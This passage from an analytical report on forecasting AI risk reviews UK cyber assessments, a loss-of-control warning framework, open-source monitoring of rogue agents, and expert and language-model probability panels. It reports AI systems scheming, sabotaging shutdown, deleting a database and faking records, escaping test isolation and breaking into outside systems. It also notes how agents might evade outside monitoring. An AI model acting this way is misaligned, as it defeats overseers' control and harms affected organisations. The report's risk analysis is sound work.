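Only five of the 25 trainees followed ACH's rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, so another defence is that they didn't really use ACH. But even the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook teaches a version that departs from that rule. The experiment therefore tests ACH as agencies teach it and analysts apply it, which is what readers of their forecasts need to know about. It was also small, with about 25 people in each group, so the result is compatible with ACH raising the share of correct answers by almost 30 percentage points or lowering it by almost 25. Richards Heuer, who developed the technique, argued that it also helps groups see where they disagree, but Dhami and colleagues found little evidence either way.

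This evidence gives no reason to trust a forecast more because its author used ACH. Listing rival explanations still seems worth the time, as long as the analyst accounts for base rates separately. The experiment did not test the key assumptions check.

### Three official assessments of AI

British officials have applied their yardstick to AI misuse in three public reports. The UK government published *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* in 2023. In January 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on computer security, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covered the next two years. It published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025.

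None of the three gives a confidence rating, although their authors clearly had doubts. In 2025 the NCSC wrote that "technical surprise is likely", using a likelihood term to express something close to low confidence. Yet five of its six key judgements contain "almost certainly", and a reader can't tell how much a surprise would change any given judgement.

The periods are also loosely defined. The 2023 assessment judged it "unlikely" (25–35%) that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking "by 2025", which could mean before 2025 began or before it ended. Elsewhere it referred to the next 18 months. The judgement seems to have held at least until the spring of 2025, because in May of that year the NCSC still described fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks as not yet developed. However, the NCSC is part of the same government that produced the 2023 assessment, and it was describing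 a slightly different event.

Another judgement from 2023 was that open-source models were "highly unlikely" (10–20%) to be more capable than leading commercial ones by 2025. Anyone can run the same tests on both kinds of model, but the authors didn't say which test would settle the question. They wrote that criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in using AI to create novel malware, but "less likely" isn't a yardstick term, and they didn't say what they were comparing it with. They also predicted that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge, which could hardly turn out to be wrong.

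The NCSC's main judgement in January 2024 was that AI would "almost certainly" (95% or more) increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, a period that has now ended. In a later press release, *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, the NCSC said that criminals were using AI to do this, in nearly the same words and citing its own assessment. This is weak confirmation, because the forecast gave no starting figure and checking it would mean estimating how many attacks there would have been without AI. The NCSC had proposed treating growth in the volume and complexity of attacks as a sign that attackers were using AI effectively, but attacks can also grow because more criminals take them up or defences lapse.

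It had also judged that the more advanced uses of AI in hacking were "unlikely" before 2025. By May 2025 it was "almost certain" that attackers were already using AI to look for software flaws and ways to exploit them. It didn't say when they had started or whether such work counted as advanced, so we can't tell whether the earlier judgement was right.

The 2024 assessment states its key assumption, that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the period. The NCSC also said that a breakthrough would undermine its judgements on malware and on exploiting unknown flaws, but it did not say how likely a breakthrough was. Suppose an attack has a 15% chance without a breakthrough and a 60% chance with one. If a breakthrough has a 20% chance, the overall chance of an attack is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 60% = 24%. "Unlikely" would describe that chance better than "highly unlikely".

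In May 2025 the NCSC judged the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks "unlikely to 2027", a period that hasn't ended, and added that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop". Fourteen months later, by Hugging Face's account, autonomous agents carried out an intrusion into its systems from start to finish. Whether the intrusion counts as such an attack depends on what "advanced" means and on whether the NCSC meant to include attacks that no one intended. If it does count, an event that "unlikely" puts at 25–35% has happened, which doesn't by itself show poor judgement. The NCSC gave no likelihood for its statement about skilled people, and that statement looks wrong in this case.

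### A number with a range

Sentinel, a team that watches for large-scale catastrophes, states its probabilities as numbers. Each week its software goes through millions of news items, language models make a first selection, and human forecasters estimate probabilities for what seems important. In a brief from the summer of 2025, Sentinel put the chance of an officially recognised famine in part of Gaza by the end of the year at 41%, with a range of 25% to 50%, up from 18% in March. It put the chance that Meta would have the most capable general-purpose AI system internally at the end of the year at 8%, with a range of 5% to 18%, though an outsider would find that outcome hard to verify.

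A forecast stated as a single number is easy to score. The brief also reports that a month earlier the team had put the chance of a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas within thirty days at 44%, and that none occurred. A British analyst would have called a 44% chance a "realistic possibility", and anyone scoring the forecast would have had to choose a number within the range that term covers.

The range is harder to interpret, and the brief doesn't define it. It could mean any of several things:

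- **Disagreement.** The range runs from the lowest to the highest estimate in the team, perhaps without the extremes. A narrow range then shows that the forecasters agree, and they may all have made the same mistake.
- **Uncertainty about a rate.** The retailer's 20 incidents in 100 shop-months are compatible with a true monthly rate of roughly 14% to 27%.
- **Expected movement.** The hospital's 20% will become 16% or 36% after one month, depending on what happens. Later estimates can show whether a range of this kind was honest.
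- **Rival methods.** The two figures worked out earlier for an agent breaking into a government system, 12% and 49%, would be the ends of such a range.

A natural reading of Sentinel's ranges is that they show disagreement among forecasters, because the team calls its number an aggregate and the number often sits off-centre in the range, as 8% does between 5% and 18%. Whatever the ranges mean, readers can't check them against the outcome as they could check a forecast of three to ten incidents against the final count. A famine either happens or doesn't, and neither result shows that "25% to 50%" was correct.

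A range of probabilities partly serves as a confidence rating, and readers can compare its figures with the probability at which they would change a decision. A company that would change its plans only if Meta's chance exceeded 20% can ignore the spread from 5% to 18%, because every value in it leads to the same choice. If the company's threshold were 10%, the choice would depend on which end of the range was closer to the truth, and the company would have reason to ask the forecasters why they differed.

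## What can warning indicators say about loss of control?

A forecaster who gives an event a 2% chance this month needs a way to decide when to raise or lower it. One approach is to list the signs that should appear before the event and then watch for them. Intelligence agencies call this indications and warning. US analysts developed it after the Second World War to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and build-ups of military equipment.

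Analysts who use warning indicators choose which signs to watch for before anything happens, so that they can't later pick out whichever facts fit the outcome. They then collect observations of those signs and sort them into warning levels. Each level has a response that the people responsible have agreed on beforehand.

An indicator is a possible sign, while an indication is a sign that somebody has observed. For example, "an AI agent obtains passwords that nobody gave it" is an indicator, and a log showing that a particular agent did so is an indication. A long list of indicators is not evidence of danger, since anyone can list possible signs without having observed any of them.

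### A framework for loss of control

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applied the method to AI. Its report, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), draws mainly on four closed-door discussions held between April and October 2025 with people from leading AI companies, safety research organisations, universities and policy groups. The institute also interviewed researchers and engineers and ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their response to an invented crisis. The report's seven indicators are informed opinion about what might come before a serious loss of control, because there was no set of past disasters to study.

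| Indicator | Meaning | A case they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing unwanted goals covertly while appearing to comply | Models acted covertly less often when they recognised that they were in a test |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users, or working with other AI systems to escape controls | Models learned to single out vulnerable users even when these were only 2% of the total |
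| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people | A coding assistant deleted a company's database in 2025, then made over 4,000 fake user records |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or other resources beyond the authorised limits | None labelled as such |
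| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | A game-playing system trained to collect coins ran past them once researchers had moved them |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour after release | A study of how ChatGPT's behaviour changed over time |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators have already appeared somewhere. They describe eleven groups of observations, mostly from experiments, but label none of them as unauthorised resource acquisition. One group seems to fit that label because it includes models that copied their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. The break-ins of 2026 are much clearer examples of unauthorised resource acquisition than anything on the February list.

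### Which level applied?

The framework has six warning levels. The table shortens their conditions and sets them against the incidents of 2026.

| Level | Conditions | Do the 2026 incidents fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere | No |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests | No, because the Medicare agent was doing ordinary work |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator; and/or sporadic behaviour in deployment | Yes, if only agents doing ordinary work count |
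| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system; and/or signs becoming more frequent or sophisticated | Yes, if reaching another organisation's production systems counts |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or autonomous operation that actively undermines safety mechanisms | Yes, if one condition is enough |
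| 5, emergency | Control fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm at scale; and/or autonomous pursuit of misaligned goals, with cascading effects across connected systems | Probably not, though "cascading" has no minimum size |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to say which level applied when they wrote, because they considered the question beyond the scope of their research. Their evidence rules out Levels 0 and 1, since the coding assistant deleted a database in live use, but it doesn't show which higher level applies. They call the incident isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2. However, they also find three indicators in it (deception, self-preservation and scheming), along with concealment and real damage, and those are conditions for Level 4.

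The 2026 incidents raise the same difficulty because the framework does not define "production incident." The Hugging Face intrusion and the one Meta reported both began in tests, whereas OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal during ordinary research. If a production incident requires an agent doing ordinary work, the Medicare break-in is nearly the only case described earlier that qualifies, and Level 2 fits. If the agent only has to get into someone else's working systems, several developers have had such an incident, and Level 3 fits better.

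The definition of level 4 is ambiguous. Semicolons separate its first four conditions, and it is unclear whether all of them must hold. If they must, the incidents fall short, because a handful of disclosed break-ins is hardly "widespread". If one is enough, the level is 4, because access to non-public files is arguably measurable harm. The "and/or" also allows the last condition to suffice on its own. The agents in the Hugging Face case seem to meet it, since they left their test environment and coordinated with agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate them from.

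A shorter web version, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, leaves out every "and/or". It also omits the Level 3 condition about two indicators in the same system. The Hugging Face case probably meets that condition, because the agents obtained access they weren't allowed and the full text counts working with other AI systems to escape controls as manipulation. Two careful readers could therefore reach different levels if one read the web version and the other read the full text.

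The levels also set no limit on how long an event counts. If the 2025 database deletion counts forever, the world can never return to Level 0 or 1, however well AI systems behave. A forecasting question such as "Will the warning level reach 4 by 31 December?" would be close to useless while the conditions stay this loose. Most of these problems could be fixed fairly easily by defining a production incident, writing "any two of the following" where that is meant, and counting only events from the past twelve months.

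A harder problem is that the warning may come too late, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. By Level 4, the systems may already be in wide use and may act faster than people can respond. Loss of control may also happen in a way nobody listed. For a forecast of the next few weeks, the most useful signs are probably small ones inside a single company. OpenAI had one in late May 2026, when agents reached the internet against the rules, but the leaders who needed to understand it did not. Agreeing beforehand on what such a sign means is supposed to prevent this failure.

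### Watching from outside

OpenAI could at least read its agents' logs, which outsiders normally can't do. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) ask how much people could detect from open sources, meaning information anyone can lawfully collect, such as public posts, code repositories, internet registration records and government procurement data. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists in fields including computer security, open-source investigation and AI safety. From this they listed twelve observable traces and rated each for how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal.

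Two hypothetical scenarios guide the list. In one, an agent escapes its developer, copies itself to outside servers and gathers money and computing power. In the other, a defence ministry gives an agent control of its supply chains, and the agent gradually departs from what commanders want while giving them explanations they accept. Current systems already have the abilities needed for the supply-chain scenario, and Bollinger and colleagues think it deserves more attention in the near term. It is also harder to detect from outside, because the agent has permission to use everything it touches.

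They give priority to three kinds of signal:

- **Public transcripts.** Users post conversations in which an AI system deceives them or ignores instructions. These rate high for both feasibility and value.
- **Unexpected connections.** Internet records may show an AI system contacting unfamiliar servers or copying itself. The value is high, but feasibility is low unless regulators can obtain private data.
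- **Concealment.** An AI system's account of its work may not match what it did. The value is high and feasibility medium.

The same work later gives a list of immediate priorities. It drops the last two indicators and adds disproportionate effort, such as a highly sophisticated attack on a trivial target, and network traffic to the companies that run leading models. One interviewee called monitoring that traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But ordinary software sends these companies so much traffic that volume alone is a weak signal. Another interviewee thought it was futile to try to tell agents from people by any technical traces.

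The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming. The monthly number of incidents was 4.9 times as high at the end of the period as at the beginning. This is good evidence that outsiders can collect such signs in quantity, but weaker evidence that AI systems are becoming more dangerous, because the number would also rise if more people used agents or posted their strangest conversations. The ratio of incidents to transcripts, about 0.4%, doesn't measure how often AI systems scheme, because people choose which conversations to share.

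Other examples are less encouraging. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, assigned to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The case shows that an authorised agent can do damage, but outsiders would have learned of the damage from the outage itself. Another agent was active on a code repository for 56 hours without a break, which no human could manage. Bollinger and colleagues rate continuous activity as a weak sign because a later agent could limit its activity to office hours.

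They acknowledge that the proposal is untested. They had no confirmed real incident to validate it against, and for the behavioural signs they relied on the judgement of three experts. One of them pointed out that security teams don't currently record whether an attack involved AI, so the data for a proper test doesn't exist on any scale. Their paper is dated 23 June 2026, five days after OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal and months before the public heard about the incident.

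Most of the priority signals would probably have revealed neither OpenAI case. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so no customer could have posted a transcript. The agents presumably also reached their models through OpenAI's own network, where outsiders couldn't watch the traffic. The signal of disproportionate effort fits the Hugging Face case well, since the agents broke into a real company for the sake of a test, but nobody outside could have recognised this until the motive was known. Open-source monitoring seems better suited to agents that customers run than to those a developer keeps inside the company.

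### How much should a sign change the forecast?

Finding that a sign came before an event is not enough to make it a good indicator. It must also be less common when no event follows. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(sign | event follows) / P(sign | no event follows).

Multiplying the odds of an event by a warning sign's likelihood ratio gives the odds once the sign has appeared. Suppose a loss-of-control event has a 2% chance in any given month, and a certain sign appears before 60% of such events and in 20% of the months that no event follows. The sign's likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so its appearance raises the odds from 2:98 to 6:98, a probability of 6/104, or about 6%.

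Counting months gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 months, 20 are followed by an event. The sign appears in 12 of those 20 and in 196 of the other 980, so only 12 of the 208 months with the sign are followed by an event. The sign nearly triples the probability of an event, but about 94% of the warnings are false alarms. When the sign doesn't appear, the probability falls to about 1%.

The next table keeps the initial 2% and changes the quality of the sign.

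| Sign appears before events | Sign appears in quiet months | Likelihood ratio | Probability once the sign appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 6% |
| 100% | 20% | 5 | 9% |
| 60% | 2% | 30 | 38% |
| 95% | 95% | 1 | 2% |

A sign that appears before every event but also in a fifth of quiet months is only slightly more useful than the original one. Making the sign rare in quiet months helps far more. A sign that appears before 95% of events and in 95% of quiet months should not change the forecast, though it would look impressive in any account written after a disaster.

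The main weakness of the seven indicators as forecasting tools is that they need not be any rarer when no loss-of-control event is coming. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define an indicator only as behaviour that "could signal progression toward a Loss of Control event". Deception by some AI system somewhere probably occurs every month, so another example is almost no help in forecasting the month ahead. A narrower sign, such as agents at a particular company reaching the internet from a test that should have been isolated, is more promising. This did happen at OpenAI before the intrusion, but that is one case, and nobody has published how often agents at OpenAI or elsewhere have reached the internet this way without anything worse following.

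No one has measured either rate for any of these indicators, so the 60% and 20% above are invented. A warning level therefore describes what people have observed and is not a probability. Two forecasters could agree that the world is at Level 3, yet one might put the chance of a serious event in the next six months at 2% and the other at 40%. The level can also change without any change in the danger. Australia's September announcement of the Medicare breach added an incident to the public record, but the break-in had happened in June. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority, but they don't present the 5% as an estimate or connect it to any warning level.

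Developers could start measuring the rates now by recording each month whether a chosen sign appeared and whether an unauthorised break-in followed. If several signs tend to occur together, developers would also need to record the combinations, because multiplying the separate ratios would count the same evidence more than once. The false-alarm rate would become clear fairly soon because there are many quiet months. The share of break-ins preceded by the sign would be harder to estimate because there are few break-ins. If the sign had preceded three out of five, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. With false alarms in 20% of quiet months, the 6% in the example could then be anywhere from 1.5% to 9%. At the low end, seeing the sign would be a reason to lower the forecast.

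## How do panels of experts, forecasters and language models reach a probability?

Nobody has measured how often warning signs come before an AI disaster, so most published probabilities of such disasters rest on judgement. In a process called elicitation, researchers put a question to a group of people, or more recently to several language models, and combine the answers into one number. Three recent projects produced figures ranging from 0.3% to 21.5% for roughly the next five years. The projects asked about different events, chose different respondents and combined the answers in different ways.

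### A survey that returns to the same people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer new questions every month. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part, and the surveys are due to run for three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Each monthly survey, or wave, works like this:

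1. The Institute writes the questions. For some of them it also describes a scenario, such as rapid AI progress, that everyone has to assume.
2. Participants give a probability. For a date or an amount they give several values with a probability for each. They also explain their reasoning in writing.
3. The Institute reports each group's median, the answer with half the group above it and half below.

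A panel's result can depend heavily on whether it is reported as a median or a mean. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that when 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher than the typical respondent's answer because it gives more weight to the minority who think catastrophe is likely. A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. In LEAP's early surveys, about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

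Researchers can also misdescribe the result. An early LEAP question asked participants to predict how the panel itself would later judge an outcome, rather than how likely the outcome was. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the write-up after a reader pointed out that it did not clearly distinguish the two.

### What the panel said in mid-2026

The Institute ran Wave 9 between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about that summer's break-ins. In this wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both assigned a quarter of the chance to the period up to 2031 and half to the period up to 2035.

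The superforecasters' answers therefore imply a chance of about 18% by 2031, and the experts' answers imply about 16%. Both figures are approximate because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters give the event a 90%, 60% and 20% chance of ever happening, and put 10%, 25% and 60% of that chance by 2031. The medians are 60% and 25%, which multiply to 15%. But the forecasters' individual products are 9%, 15% and 12%, and their median is 12%.

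The 16% also covers more than misuse and loss of control. Participants most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They less often expected it to come from transport accidents or from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. A power grid failure caused by a faulty AI demand forecast is neither misuse nor loss of control, so the experts' probability for a misuse or loss-of-control event of this size by 2031 should be below 16%.

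The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel about a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It asked for separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median expert's assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
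|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The difference between slow and rapid progress is roughly fivefold for 2050 and 2100, as the Institute's summary says, but more than twelvefold for 2030, so the pace of progress matters most over the shortest period.

If progress could only be slow or rapid, each forecast that assumes neither would be a weighted average of the forecasts for slow and rapid progress, as in the earlier example of an AI breakthrough. The weight on rapid progress would be about a quarter for both 2030 and 2050. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 60% likely can use that weight instead and get 0.4 × 0.08% + 0.6 × 1%, or about 0.6% by 2030.

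Most of these forecasts will take years to check, but the first ones for cybercrime losses are for 2026. People reported nearly $21 billion of losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion reported in 2022. For 2026, the median expert expects $25 billion if progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the median forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion, respectively.

The first check will be weaker than it sounds. Both 2026 forecasts depend on how fast AI progresses up to 2030, so nobody will know which one to score when the FBI publishes its figure. A total of $18 billion or $45 billion would count against both. But if losses keep growing at their average rate since 2022, about 27% a year, they will reach roughly $27 billion, which lies between the two forecasts. A result near that would not show that the experts forecast better than a simple extrapolation of the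 trend. The FBI's figure also includes crimes that don't involve AI, and it rises when more victims report their losses.

### Anonymous rounds with feedback

A Delphi study asks people the same questions several times and shows them one another's answers in between. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland used this method for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which covered 24 risks:

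1. In September 2025 each expert rated the risks they knew about. For severity, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how much harm they expected over the next five years.
2. In October the researchers showed them the combined results and other people's reasons with the names removed. The experts could then revise their answers.
3. In November they did this once more.
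4. The researchers took the mean of the experts' distributions for each risk.

Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the others, and reading others' reasons helps people who had misread a question. But people may also move towards the group's answer only because they have seen it, and then their agreement adds no information. The researchers filled in each expert's earlier answers for the later rounds, which saved work but also made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged.

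The 272 experts came from 37 countries. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others joined through professional networks or volunteered on a public form. Among those who gave details, 79% were in North America or Europe and 45% worked at universities. Only nine worked for a leading AI company. Of the 272, 214 finished all three rounds. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so no estimate draws on all 272 experts.

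The experts gave separate answers for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

| Risk | Catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
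| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" is the closest of these to misuse, and "AI misalignment", meaning systems that act against human goals, is the closest to loss of control. "Dangerous capabilities" includes both. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It does not account for any tendency of such experts to be wrong in the same direction.

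The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm. Besides the deaths, financial losses and collapse of democratic norms mentioned earlier, its "catastrophic" level includes a total surveillance state and a global breakdown of truth and trust. The researchers first set the financial threshold for this level at $10 billion, but found in a pilot test that some risks already cost more than that every year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion without raising the $10 billion cap on the level below, so an expert who expected $50 billion of losses had to choose between a level that was too low and one that was too high.

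The chance that at least one of the 18 risks given at least a 10% chance turns catastrophic depends on how correlated they are. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they were as correlated as possible, it would be 21.5%, the largest single figure. The researchers did not ask for this probability, and they warn against inferring a high one from their results because the risks are probably correlated.

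### Asking language models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts from language models through a project called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), described in its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). AIRO's operators choose the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests, and allow only one from each model family. According to the Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model then searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The published forecast is the unweighted median, which for four models is the midpoint of the middle two. The whole process runs every week.

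AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. On 10 September the medians were as follows.

| Cause | Within 12 months | By end of 2030 | By end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as the proximate cause | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% |
| Any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% |

The forecasts for AI imply that the risk grows quickly. The 0.46 percentage points added after the first year cover about 3.3 years, which is 0.14 points a year, or 14 times the first year's risk. That could make sense if AI is expected to become much more capable. The forecasts for other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, are harder to explain. Subtracting the first row from the second gives a risk of 0.03% for the first year and about 0.18 points a year after it, a sixfold rise. Subtracting medians gives only approximate results, and a pandemic that began late in the first year would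 kill most of its victims after the year ended. Even so, the pattern suggests that the models' short and long forecasts may be inconsistent with each other.

The models also gave different probabilities for an AI catastrophe by 2050, ranging from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of the four answers was 6%, so the middle two must both be at least 4.5%, and Opus 5 was well below the other three. If another model like Opus 5 replaced one of those three, the median would fall sharply even if the danger had not changed. Anyone following the weekly figures therefore needs to know when the list of models changed.

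AIRO also examines how risk depends on AI progress. The models' median forecast for the top score on the capabilities index was 176 on 10 March 2027. When each model instead assumed a higher score, one that it gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded, the forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%. LEAP found a much larger, twelvefold difference, but it compared two very different versions of 2030, while AIRO compared six months of average progress with six months of good progress.

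When four language models give similar answers, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasters. AIRO's first four models all came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and learned from much of the same text. Kauk found similar answers even across 33 developers when he put the extinction question quoted earlier to 241 language models without web access. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the middle 90% of human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that their answers probably echo what people have written, including published polls of experts.

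A standard formula shows how little such agreement adds. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* models is as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.8, four models are worth 1.18 independent ones and 241 models are worth 1.25. Adding models from the same mould makes the average steadier without making it much more accurate. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) applies the Delphi method to language models, and the same limit would apply there, because models that share their errors cannot correct one another by exchanging reasons.

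Single answers from a model are noisy as well. Kauk asked every question five times. Differences between models and their settings accounted for only about 54% of the variation among single answers, and the rest was chance variation between runs. Averaging five answers raised that share to 85%. A small change in a weekly forecast could therefore be noise unless each model has answered several times.

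AIRO's models give 0.47% for 2030, close to the 0.3% from LEAP's experts, but their 6% for 2050 is three times the experts' 2%. So the models are not simply repeating LEAP's results, although their web searches could easily find them. The difference might reflect better reasoning or a different mistake, and neither forecast will resolve soon enough to show which.

### Does skill on ordinary questions carry over?

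The Institute takes the models seriously mainly because of their record on ForecastBench, its test of how accurately AI systems forecast real events. Software generates the test's "dataset" questions from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics, while its "market" questions come from four forecasting platforms, including Metaculus and Manifold. An earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5.

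By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the superforecasters about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were around 0.15. These results are compatible with equal skill but do not prove it, because a test with too few questions could also miss a real difference.

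Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within weeks. It has an interest in the answer, but some of its points are strong. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how superforecasters would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, while superforecasters normally work in teams and update theirs. The Institute also says that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

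Another objection is that forecasters may be copying the market. ForecastBench shows them the market price for market questions, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it once he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity on these questions may therefore mean only that both sides stay close to the market price.

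*AI forecasting in 2026* reviews earlier claims that AI systems match superforecasters and concludes that none had ruled out chance or leakage, where a system finds the answer to a question that has already resolved. One claim rested on a Brier score of 0.108 on past questions, against the superforecasters' 0.111.

Even if the July claim is right, ForecastBench differs from forecasting a disaster in three ways. A system that enters the test usually has 225 resolved dataset questions within about ten days, so its developers soon find out whether its probabilities are too high or too low. Most of the questions also come with historical data, such as years of prices or temperatures. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters noted that AI does well on data-rich questions and struggles where data are sparse. Finally, forecasters have no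 well-informed market price to use for a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of humanity.

The lack of feedback is the hardest of these to overcome. If AIRO's estimate of 0.47% by the end of 2030 were ten times too low, the true chance would be 4.7%. An observer would then need about 62 independent periods of the same length, or more than 260 years, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such catastrophe. Good scores on ForecastBench are some reason to prefer these models to ones that forecast badly, because skills such as finding evidence and noticing base rates should help with any question. But those scores give little reason to trust 0.47% over 0.1% or 2%.

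### Why do the panels disagree?

The table compares the forecasts that end in 2030 or 2031.

| Source | What has to happen | Probability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | One event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | about 16% | Product of medians |
| Delphi, weapons and cyberattacks | A million deaths, $100 billion or another catastrophic harm | 21% | Mean |
| Delphi, AI misalignment | The same | about 17% | Mean |
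| AIRO | Over 800 million deaths | 0.47% | Median of four models |
| LEAP experts | Over 800 million deaths | 0.3% | Median |

The Delphi figures look inconsistent with LEAP's. The Delphi experts gave a million deaths from a single category of risk a higher probability than LEAP's experts gave 50 deaths from any AI cause.

The explanation starts with the word "or" in both definitions, which lets an event qualify without reaching the death toll. Both questions set the same financial threshold, $100 billion, so the death tolls matter only to people who were thinking about deaths. The Delphi experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm, though it is hard to see how it would kill a million people by 2030. Presumably many of them were thinking of financial losses or damage to democracy.

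The same sum is also easier to reach in the Delphi study. LEAP's question is about an event, whereas the Delphi experts estimated the harm from each risk over five years, so they could reasonably add up many small losses. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. If AI raised that by just 4%, it would add $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. On this reading, cyberattacks could cause catastrophic harm without any incident making the news. The $500 billion estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the low end, AI would have to raise the cost of cybercrime by 20% to add the same amount.

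Averaging the answers also raises the estimates. In the survey of 1,321 researchers, the mean was about three times the median. If opinions in the Delphi study were equally skewed, its 21% mean for weapons and cyberattacks would correspond to a median of around 6% or 7%. The study's data are public, so anyone can calculate the actual medians.

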